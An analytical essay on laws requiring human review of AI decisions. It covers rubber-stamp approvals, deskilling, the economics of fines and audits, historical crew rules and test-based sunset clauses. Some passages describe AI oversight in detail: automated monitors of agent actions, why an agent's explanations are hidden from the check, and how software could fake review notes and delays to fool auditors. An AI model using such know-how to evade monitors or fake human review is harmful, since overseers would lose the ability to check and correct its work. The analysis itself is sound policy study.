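| Dignitary | Showing respect to the person affected | Disputed, since some think that a human's presence is enough |
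| Accountability | Being liable or open to blame | Often yes in law, though unfairly |
| Stand-in | Showing that somebody has done something about the risk | Yes |
| Friction | Slowing the system down | A little, since even a click takes time |
| "Warm body" | Keeping a human in a job | Yes |
| Interface | Linking the system to the people who use it | No |

Lawmakers usually defend human review by citing the roles in the first four rows, but a signature alone mainly secures those in the lower rows. A nurses' union might accept that because its members would keep their jobs, but it would not help a patient who wanted somebody to look for a mistake.

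Crootof and colleagues describe a common error they call the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A legislature sees that software handles unusual cases badly and that people handle them well, so it adds a person and expects the strengths of both. But this creates a new job that people do badly, such as staying alert through hours of correct answers. Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers should regulate the whole arrangement, including the software's display and the reviewer's training and workload. They cite railways and nuclear reactors as industries where regulators have done so.

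The policy scholar Ben Green made a harsher criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). As Wilson and colleagues quote it, such policies rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and create "a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and avoid responsibility for the harm. On this view, ineffective human review is worse than none, because an agency that couldn't promise review might have had to fix the software or abandon it. Green proposes moving the duty of oversight from individual reviewers to institutions.

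Michigan's experience is some evidence against Green. The state used software to detect fraud in unemployment claims. The software sent people questionnaires, accused those who didn't answer of fraud, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. According to Crootof and colleagues, a later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong. Where a human had reviewed the case, 44% were wrong. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, but the gap is so large that the reviewers probably spared many innocent people, even though a 44% error rate is still poor. And Green could reply that no agency should have used that software at all.

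### Blame without control

A reviewer who can't really influence a decision may still take the blame for it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

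Crootof and colleagues give the example of the destroyer USS John McCain, which collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. The ship's new navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain put it into manual mode. He didn't know that this removed safeguards and let sailors accidentally transfer the steering from one station to another. The notice showing which station had control was in such small type that neither helmsman saw that the wrong station had it. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system for its destroyers.

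Blame for the crashes of two Boeing 737 Max airliners also fell first on the pilots. Investigators later found that the automated flight control system was flawed and that Boeing had misled the regulator about the system, so the pilots' training materials lacked adequate information about it.

According to Crootof and colleagues, American judges regularly hold a human in the loop liable for accidents involving robots, rather than the people who designed or bought the machine. California's AB 2575, which Governor Newsom vetoed, was partly meant to prevent this in hospitals.

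A collaboration-only rule would put many more people in this position, because it requires someone to sign every decision. Unless the law also covers whoever sets the workload, an insurer can blame the physician who spent 1.2 seconds on a file, even though the insurer designed the job to take 1.2 seconds.

### Losing the skill to disagree

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that operators get less practice over time as machines do more of their job, so they are least prepared when a machine fails and they have to step in.

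The best-known evidence from AI concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for growths that could become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied colonoscopies that doctors did without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the introduction, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

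Six percentage points is a large drop in a few months, but lost skill may not explain all of it. The researchers compared two periods, and the patients in them may have differed. Critics also pointed out that the centres did nearly twice as many examinations in the second period, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired. The study needs repeating with doctors randomly assigned to work with or without AI.

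Other evidence is even more preliminary. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that measured reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, though this doesn't show that the writers lost any ability. Professional Go players played better after strong programs appeared, but they studied with the programs and then competed without them, whereas a radiologist who uses AI on every scan never has to work without it.

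If the Polish result holds up, it weakens the argument that a required human provides a backup. Legally requiring a person to take part in decisions won't preserve their ability to notice the software's mistakes over the years unless they also spend some time working without it. Hospitals could schedule sessions without AI, but patients seen in them would go without whatever benefit it offers.

### What might make the review real

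The most popular remedy is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the software's. This keeps them from simply copying it, and the record shows whether they later changed their minds. But the method takes as long as deciding without software, so an agency like Nevada's, which wanted to save time, would be unlikely to adopt it. Mitchell and colleagues also mention early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

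Judging before seeing the software's answer doesn't clearly improve accuracy either. It made no clear difference in the trial by Everett and colleagues, and in the kidney trial doctors often kept their own wrong diagnoses. Judging first does produce a real second opinion, but the person who gave it may be the wrong one to choose between it and the software's answer. An insurer could instead send disagreements to another physician without marking which answer came from the software, and would then pay for a second review of only the disputed files.

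Independent corroboration means checking the output against something the software didn't supply. California's law on dismissals doesn't require this, since an employer may check a score against the data behind it. Even searching elsewhere can mislead. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people long answers written by GPT-4 and let them research the claims online. After their research, the participants were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Half of them also received GPT-4's guidance on how to check its own claims, which gave them no overall advantage.

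In another experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people answer hard questions on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Half of them read the model's arguments for both possible answers before discussing the question with it. They were more accurate than the other half when the model was wrong, but not overall. A physician who sees a case for approval next to each drafted refusal might therefore catch more wrong refusals but also overturn some correct ones. That could be worthwhile where a wrong refusal does much more harm than a wrong approval.

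Human reviewers might also do better if they saw the patient's records and the proposed decision without the software's argument for it. Anthropic hides an AI agent's explanations from the automated check that reviews its actions, so that those explanations can't lead the check to approve something dangerous. When engineers let the check see the agent's messages and the results of its actions, it became worse at spotting actions that went too far. The engineers tested only a model, however, so applying this result to people is a guess.

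Organisations can also plant known errors among the real cases and count how many the reviewer catches. Anthropic's study did this once per tester and exposed a weakness that an approval rate could not have revealed. Suppose an insurer plants ten wrong refusals among each physician's files and sets a pass mark of eight. A physician who notices 90% of errors would pass about 93% of the time, and one who notices half would pass about 5% of the time. If one file in a hundred is planted, a physician must review a thousand files to complete the test, but it adds only 1% to the workload.

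Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance that managers could use for other purposes, and that people may learn to score well on the measure without reviewing any better. The planted errors also have to resemble the software's real mistakes, because a reviewer who learns to spot crude fakes may still miss a plausible refusal that misreads one clause.

A minimum review time is easier to inspect, but a physician can also evade it more easily, by leaving a file open and looking at something else. It would also be expensive. At five minutes each, Cigna's 300,000 refusals would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full-time for two months. Cigna would probably not have hired them. Former executives told ProPublica that properly processing a refusal can cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests on the PXDX list, and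 before the system existed Cigna found it cheaper to pay such claims. A minimum time would therefore lead insurers to approve more small claims, including some for useless tests, and everyone who pays premiums would share the cost.

Breaks and rotation are cheaper, but their benefit is limited. Anthropic's testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after more than 50 requests. Rest might therefore triple a tired reviewer's rejection rate, but the reviewer would still miss about five out of six dangerous commands.

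A law could protect dissent by forbidding employers to punish people for overriding software, as California's AB 2575 would have done for health workers. Mitchell and colleagues add that organisations should drop volume targets and shouldn't let people give approvals they benefit from. No trial has measured how such protection affects the quality of decisions. It would also protect bad overrides, and the studies of hiring managers and bail judges suggest there are many. An employer that can't discipline anyone for overriding too often could still show each reviewer how their overrides turned out.

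Asking people less often may help more than any of these. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of requests to run a single action, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before it starts work. Some of those rejections will be matters of taste, but people clearly read the plans. Someone who approves a few large decisions a day can give each one some thought. A collaboration-only rule requires a human decision in every case, however routine, which uses up the attention that difficult cases need.

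## Would the rule last once AI working alone does better?

While people still improve the software's results, a company loses little by obeying a collaboration-only rule. Once the software does better alone, the human costs money and adds mistakes, so the company has reason to drop the human. How long the rule then lasts depends on what a company gains by breaking it and how likely a regulator is to notice.

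### How large the fine must be

A company that cares only about money will obey the rule if the chance of getting caught times the penalty is at least what it gains by dropping the human. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insurer pays a physician $120 an hour and a proper review takes five minutes. Dropping the review saves $10 per decision. If a regulator audits one decision in 1,000 and detects 30% of the breaches it audits, the chance of catching any one breach is 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.0003. The penalty must therefore be at least $10 / 0.0003, or about $33,000 per breach.

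Few legislatures would set a fine that high for one unreviewed file. California's new act on dismissals sets a fine of $500 per violation. For $500 to cancel out a gain of $10, the regulator would have to audit one decision in 15.

As the software improves, the gain from dropping the human grows. If the physician's involvement causes five extra mistakes per hundred files and the insurer spends $100 correcting each one, dropping the physician saves another $5 per decision. The necessary penalty then rises to $50,000.

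The calculation favors the regulator more if a company removes the human from every decision. If an insurer does this for 100,000 decisions, about 100 of them will be audited, and the auditors will almost certainly catch at least one breach. If the law then lets the regulator fine the insurer for every decision made without a human, a fine of slightly more than $10 per decision is enough. A small insurer with 1,000 decisions would have only about one audited, so the fine would have to be about $33 per decision. A company that removes the human only occasionally, such as on busy afternoons, is the hardest to catch.

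An insurer can also keep the physician but cut the review to two seconds, which costs about 7 cents. Suppose the law counts this as a breach, but auditors recognise it only 10% of the time because the file contains a signature. The table shows the average cost per decision, including the expected fine.

| Fine per detected breach | No human | Two-second approval | Five-minute review |
|---|---|---|---|
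| $100 | $0.03 | $0.08 | $10.00 |
| $1,000 | $0.30 | $0.17 | $10.00 |
| $40,000 | $12.00 | $4.07 | $10.00 |
| $110,000 | $33.00 | $11.07 | $10.00 |

A $40,000 fine stops the insurer from dropping the physician, but a two-second approval still costs less than half as much as a real review. The real review becomes the cheapest option only when the fine passes about $99,000. If the law requires only a signature, the two-second approval isn't a breach, so it costs 7 cents whatever the fine.

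Better software makes this worse. A physician who never disagrees with the software is exactly as accurate as the software, so once the software does better alone, two-second approvals produce fewer mistakes than careful reviews. A regulator that punished quick approvals would make decisions about patients less accurate, and patients might not welcome that. The rule would probably stay on the books, but the approvals would become a formality, as they already had at Cigna.

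### The same letter either way

A food inspector can test a sample of meat for bacteria, but a regulator can't tell from a refusal letter whether a physician spent five minutes on the file or none. The regulator has to find out how the company produced the letter. The company keeps the login records and review times, and its software could easily write a plausible review note and hold each letter back for five minutes.

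Staffing is harder to fake. Reviewing 100,000 files at five minutes each takes about 8,300 hours, or a year of full-time work for four to five physicians. An inspector who finds that the insurer employs only one physician knows that nobody reviewed most of the files properly. Employing five doesn't prove that they did the reviews, but employees can report what really happens.

The human share of the work is hard to measure even when a company volunteers figures. In October 2026 Anthropic told investors in a filing that its AI model Claude had written more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing doesn't say how much of the code went into use without human changes. It also doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a set of changes. Chan, Padarath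 and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose metrics for how far AI has taken over AI research and whether human oversight is keeping up, because existing data mostly measure what models can do. A regulator enforcing a collaboration-only rule would need similar metrics for every industry it covered.

### Speed and foreign rivals

In some work, the delay a human adds matters more than the human's salary. Electronic trading systems respond to price changes in far less than a thousandth of a second, while a person needs about a fifth of a second just to react to a light. A firm that had someone approve each order would always be trading on outdated prices.

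Unsupervised trading can go badly wrong. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes because of faulty software. Someone approving each order might have noticed the problem, but the firm couldn't have done that business if every order needed approval. It needed automatic limits and someone who could stop the program quickly, an arrangement known as having a human on the loop.

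Language models work more slowly, but companies are starting to use them in markets too. Anthropic (2026) reported in the March edition of its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, that automated workflows for trading and market operations had at least doubled their share of traffic in three months. This traffic comes from companies that build Claude into their own software. Many of these workflows only watch prices or suggest investments to a trader, so a human may still place the order.

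Defence has the same problem with higher stakes. A missile flying at one kilometre a second, detected 20 kilometres away, arrives in 20 seconds. In Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says nobody has argued to him for letting AI launch nuclear weapons or against letting it intercept incoming missiles. He finds the cases in between harder, such as a plane that appears to be on its way to bomb South Korea when there is no time to ask a human. If a collaboration-only rule had an exception for emergencies, whoever defines an emergency would decide those cases.

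Competition from abroad changes the sums in a less obvious way. Suppose a bank sells a service for $100 that costs $95 to provide with human review and $85 without. If all banks obey the rule, each earns $5 per customer. A bank that secretly drops the review earns $15, so it gains $10 per customer by cheating.

Now a foreign bank that needs no human offers the service for $90. At that price, a domestic bank would lose $5 per customer if it obeyed the rule, so it would give up the business and earn nothing. If it cheated, it could match the price and earn $5 per customer. The gain from cheating has halved, so under the same audits a fine of about $17,000 would prevent it. But a bank deterred by the fine leaves the market, and its former customers get decisions made abroad by AI alone. Before that happens, the bank will probably ask the legislature to repeal the rule.

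Regulators can't fine an army for breaking the rule. A drone that needs an operator's approval to fire looks the same to an enemy as one that doesn't, so each side has reason to suspect that the other has stopped requiring approval. The American and Chinese statements on human control don't provide for inspections that could check this.

Companies that favour limits behave in a similar way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing for its stock market listing as a refusal to slow down unless the whole industry does, and as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't automate its own development. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow its work so that safety measures could catch up. Two months later the non-profit METR, which Anthropic had invited to examine its internal data, found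 that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Amodei may well be sincere, but a company that slowed alone would mostly give up its lead.

### How long human help stays useful

None of this pressure is very strong while the human's contribution is still worth their pay. *Cyborg Periods*, an essay from the research group ACS, divides a field's history into up to three stages. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI. In the cyborg period, a human with AI beats both the human alone and the AI alone. In the AI period, the human contributes almost nothing or makes results worse. The essay put programming, trading and visual art in the cyborg period and chess and Go in the AI period. It also warned that cyborg periods might be very short and that some fields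 might skip theirs.

A comment under the essay proposes telling these periods apart by how best to split a $1,000 project budget between people and AI. In a cyborg period, the best split includes both, and would still include both if the price of either rose or fell tenfold. The AI period begins when moving even one dollar from AI to people makes the result worse.

By this test, a cyborg period could end before the human stops being useful. The physician who handles a special tenth of the files raises accuracy from 95% to 95.4%. If the insurer pays $10 to review each file, each extra correct decision costs $2,500. Spending that money on better software might correct more mistakes.

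Another reader of the essay objected that a human-engine team can't be worse than the engine, because the human can always play the engine's move. This is true only if the human has the discipline to accept the engine's move nearly every time.

The length of a cyborg period depends on how far the AI must improve before it does better alone and how fast it is improving. The thresholds that Amin and colleagues calculated for doctors using AI give a rough idea. Suppose the AI's evidence starts out as precise as the doctor's and doubles in precision every year. The AI does better alone after about six months if half of its evidence duplicates the doctor's, and after about 16 months if only a quarter does. If precision doubles every four years instead, those times become about two years and about five and a half years.

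Hospitals would lengthen the period in which doctors working with AI do better than AI alone if they trained doctors to look for information the software doesn't have. Developers would shorten it by collecting that information.

It also matters how easily the AI can practise. Chess and Go programs could play millions of games against themselves and learn the exact result of each, whereas nobody finds out whether most refused scans would have shown anything. AI may be getting better at choosing what to work on, which once seemed similarly hard to learn. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes 129 moments when one of the company's researchers had taken an unhelpful detour. Anthropic showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether Claude's step or the researcher's was better. The best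 model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. Anthropic chose moments where the human had done badly, so the figures don't show that Claude has better judgment overall. But the rise in five months suggests that humans may not keep their advantage in judgment for long.

### What companies do without a mandate

Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reports Anthropic's finding that, in early 2025, 57% of uses of Claude leaned toward augmentation and 43% toward automation. Anthropic counts a conversation as augmentation if, for example, the user learns something, asks for feedback or works through a task with Claude, and as automation if Claude performs the task directly. The figures therefore don't show whether people did better with Claude than without it. Automation here also doesn't mean AI working alone, since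 a person who asks for a translation usually still decides what to do with it.

The split between handing tasks to AI and working with it hasn't moved steadily in either direction in the chat service. Anthropic's *Economic Index* reported in September 2025 that the share of conversations in which people handed over whole tasks had risen from 27% to 39%. But augmentation, in which people work with the AI, was at 52% in November 2025 and 53% in February 2026, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Judged by these numbers alone, people seem to like working with AI.

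However, Anthropic found that coding was shifting from its chat service to more automated workflows that needed less human involvement. By June 2026, Anthropic (2026) had concluded that chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people used Claude, because more and more sessions were long tasks that Claude carried out as an agent. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in Anthropic's chat service or its office agent, but a single instruction in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Most of the difference in how much people delegated to Claude came from their delegating more on the same tasks in Claude Code.

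People are still involved in these longer tasks. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction.

Anthropic has gone furthest. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026 and was writing more than 90% by September. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports from the filing that engineers now spend more time directing and reviewing and less time writing line by line. One employee said in the spring that they had not written any code for about five months.

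Research is moving in the same direction. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the AI could do most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervised. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any of the areas measured.

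Human review has become the bottleneck. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. The agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Without that waiting, an agent could finish the same work in a fifth of the time, which suggests how much time dropping the human could save. But some of the waiting is for instructions, and removing those would mean giving up control over what the agent does.

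Anthropic has partly automated the reviewing too. An automated reviewer reads each proposed code change, and the company estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service. A separate monitor checks every action by the roughly 30,000 agents on its main internal platform. In August these agents made more than a billion decisions, and the monitor blocked about one in 47,000. The system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a further check, and about 50 of them reach a human.

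Spending two seconds on each of those billion decisions would have taken about 3,500 people working full-time for the month, and Anthropic had 5,300 employees. At this scale, a collaboration-only rule that counted every action as a decision would be impossible to obey. Counting only finished changes to the code might be possible, but it would leave the steps in between to the software.

Anthropic sells the tools it describes, so it has reason to advertise how much they can do. Few other companies work this way yet, and Anthropic's staff are unusually good at supervising AI. Still, the company found it worthwhile to keep people choosing the goals, though no law required it to. Most of the human work that disappeared was writing code and approving single steps. A rule requiring people to choose the goals would therefore change little at Anthropic today, but requiring them to approve the steps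 would undo much of what it has built.

### Crews, cockpits and chess players

Some rules requiring a human have outlasted the need for one by decades. Firemen on steam locomotives kept the fire going and the boiler full. Diesel locomotives have no fire, but in 1937 American railroads agreed with the unions to keep firemen on most of them. The unions argued that a second person in the cab watched the track and could take over if the driver fell ill. The railroads said they were paying people for work that no longer existed.

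The dispute nearly led to a national strike in 1963, and Congress ordered binding arbitration. That November the arbitrators ruled that railroads could do without about 90% of the firemen in freight and yard service. The requirement had lasted 26 years. It lasted longer in some states, which had their own laws on the size of train crews, and in 1968 the US Supreme Court upheld those of Arkansas.

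Airliners used to carry a flight engineer as well as two pilots. New instruments took over much of the engineer's work, and in 1981 a US presidential task force concluded that two people could safely fly the new jets. Airlines stopped carrying flight engineers as they replaced their older aircraft.

Europe's legal requirement for at least two pilots on large commercial aeroplanes has survived manufacturers' interest in reducing that number. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied having one pilot fly the cruise while the other rested, and having a single pilot for the whole flight. In 2025, after a project that began in 2021, it concluded that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that either would be as safe as flying with two pilots, at least in today's cockpits. The aviation news service AIN (2025) noted that the conclusion was expected, and Airport Technology reported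 that pilots' unions had opposed the idea.

Four of EASA's five main concerns were about the human body: a pilot becoming incapacitated, tiredness, grogginess after waking, and the need to use the toilet. The fifth was the loss of cross-checking between pilots. The study compared two people with one, so it gives little evidence on whether the rule would last if an aircraft flew better with nobody on board. So far the rule has held because nobody could show that the second pilot was unnecessary.

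Chess federations still ban engines from over-the-board games, although any phone can now beat the world champion. They ban AI help, whereas a collaboration-only rule would require human help, but both kinds of rule limit the use of a superior machine. The chess ban works because spectators and sponsors want to watch people play rather than machines, and because organisers can search the players. In 2019 the grandmaster Igors Rausis was caught with a phone in a tournament toilet, and the world federation, FIDE, later banned him for six years. Correspondence players sit at home, where nobody can search them, and their federation allows engines.

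| Rule | Did the human still improve the result? | Could an inspector see a breach? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireman on diesel locomotives | Very little | Easily | Lasted 26 years, then mostly ended |
| Flight engineer | Not on the new jets | Easily | Ended as airlines changed aircraft |
| Two pilots on airliners | Nobody has shown otherwise | Easily | Still in force |
| No engines at the chessboard | No, engines play better | Fairly easily in a hall, hardly at home | Holds in halls; correspondence chess allows engines |

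The requirement to carry firemen didn't last, even though anyone could check it by counting the people in a cab. The railroads paid for the firemen, could show that trains ran without them, and had enough influence to take the dispute to Congress. The ban on computer help in chess survives because chess audiences want human players for their own sake. An insurance physician's position is closer to the fireman's, because the insurer pays and the patient mostly wants the right answer. A skipped review also isn't visible the way a missing fireman is.

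### What could make the rule hold

Licensing shifts the penalty to the physician, but it sustains the rule only if medical boards are willing to revoke licences. Suppose a physician who lost their licence would lose $2 million in future earnings. If a regulator has a 0.0003 chance of catching a given breach, each unreviewed signature carries an expected loss of $600 for the physician, while the $10 saving goes to the employer. Physicians would then have a strong reason to refuse to sign without reading. But if boards revoked the licence in only one in a hundred detected cases, the expected loss would fall to $6, which may worry a physician less than an angry manager.

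Liability for harm gives a hospital a reason to keep a human involved only while the human improves decisions. Once the software does better alone, the same liability gives the hospital a reason to drop the human, because it would then pay for fewer mistakes. To support the rule after that, a court would have to make hospitals liable for leaving out the human, for example by presuming that a hospital was at fault if nobody reviewed the case. One advantage of lawsuits over audits is that the injured patient's lawyer can demand the internal records.

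Enforcement is much easier with few companies to watch. A handful of manufacturers build nearly all large airliners, and a regulator can refuse to certify a single-pilot cockpit before any airline buys one. The most advanced AI also comes from only a few companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors. If an inspector inside the company noticed half of all breaches, the penalty needed to deter a breach that gains $10 would fall from $33,000 to $20. But nobody could station inspectors with every insurer, employer and clinic that uses AI.

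Buyers may also value human involvement. If patients will pay $12 more for an insurer whose physicians read every file, the insurer would lose money by dropping a $10 review, so it would keep the reviews without a law. It would still profit from advertising reviews it doesn't do, so someone would have to check. The preference could also fade. Many people who once paid a travel agent for advice now book their own flights.

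A country could address foreign rivals by applying its rule to imports. The EU already does something like this with its AI Act, which covers companies outside the EU if people use the output of their systems inside it. This can work for a loan decision, because the lender has a customer in the country whom a regulator can ask. It works badly for a machine part that AI designed abroad, since nothing in the part shows whether an engineer approved the drawing.

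American customs law offers one way to regulate how an import was made when the product itself doesn't show it. Since 2022 the United States has presumed that goods from China's Xinjiang region are made with forced labour and has barred them unless the importer proves otherwise. A country could similarly presume that nobody reviewed an imported decision unless the seller proved that someone had. Providing that proof would be expensive for sellers, and some people would start selling forged records. The approach might still be practical for a few high-stakes services, such as remote diagnosis.

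### Ending the requirement when AI passes a test

A legislature could also avoid a fight like the railroads' by writing the rule's end into the law, requiring a human only until the AI, working alone, passed a set test. EASA's position is an informal version of this. It will consider changing the cockpit crew only if data and experience from normal two-pilot flights prove that new technology improves safety. Utah's trial program for prescription renewals is simpler, since doctors stop reviewing after the first 250 renewals in each class of drug.

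Suppose doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious mistakes. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as 1.2%. Software that made a serious mistake in one renewal out of 100 would have about an 8% chance of getting through all 250 without one. To show that serious mistakes happen less than once in 10,000 renewals, the doctors would need to review about 30,000 without finding any.

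Comparing the software with a human-AI team also takes many cases. If both make mistakes on 2% of files and the law accepts software that is at most half a percentage point worse, a test with separate groups needs roughly 9,700 files in each to have an 80% chance of passing the software. A large insurer handles that many in days. For rare disasters, testing may be impractical. An architect of driver assistance systems interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* aims for fewer than one failure in 100 million hours. Demonstrating that on the road would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or 3,000 hours for each of 100,000 cars.

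The choice of comparison matters more than the number of cases. Comparing the software with a human working alone could end the requirement too early, because a human with AI may still do better than either alone. But a comparison with the insurer's own teams is easy to rig. If the reviewers approve everything in two seconds, the team scores the same as the software, and the software passes even if it performs badly. The test would have to use reviewers with enough time and training, chosen by someone other than the insurer.

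A pass should also apply only to the software version and kind of cases tested. Companies replace their models every few months, and a new version can be better on average but worse for some patients. A legislature could require a new test after each major change and have people review a random sample of decisions after the collaboration requirement ended. If mistakes rose above a set level, the collaboration requirement would return. But by then, the company might no longer employ anyone who could do the reviews.

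An end date might make the rule easier to enforce until then. A company that expects the rule to end once its software is good enough has less reason to cheat or lobby, and more reason to collect honest evidence. But it also has less reason to train reviewers it expects to let go.

An accuracy test shouldn't decide when to end a rule that had another purpose. If the law requires a judge because defendants have a claim to a human decision, more consistent sentencing by software doesn't satisfy that claim. Writing a test for ending the rule would at least force legislators to state why they want a human there. A rule meant to protect jobs can be phased out instead. The 1963 arbitrators let the railroads stop replacing firemen, but firemen with at least ten years' service could generally keep working until they retired or left.
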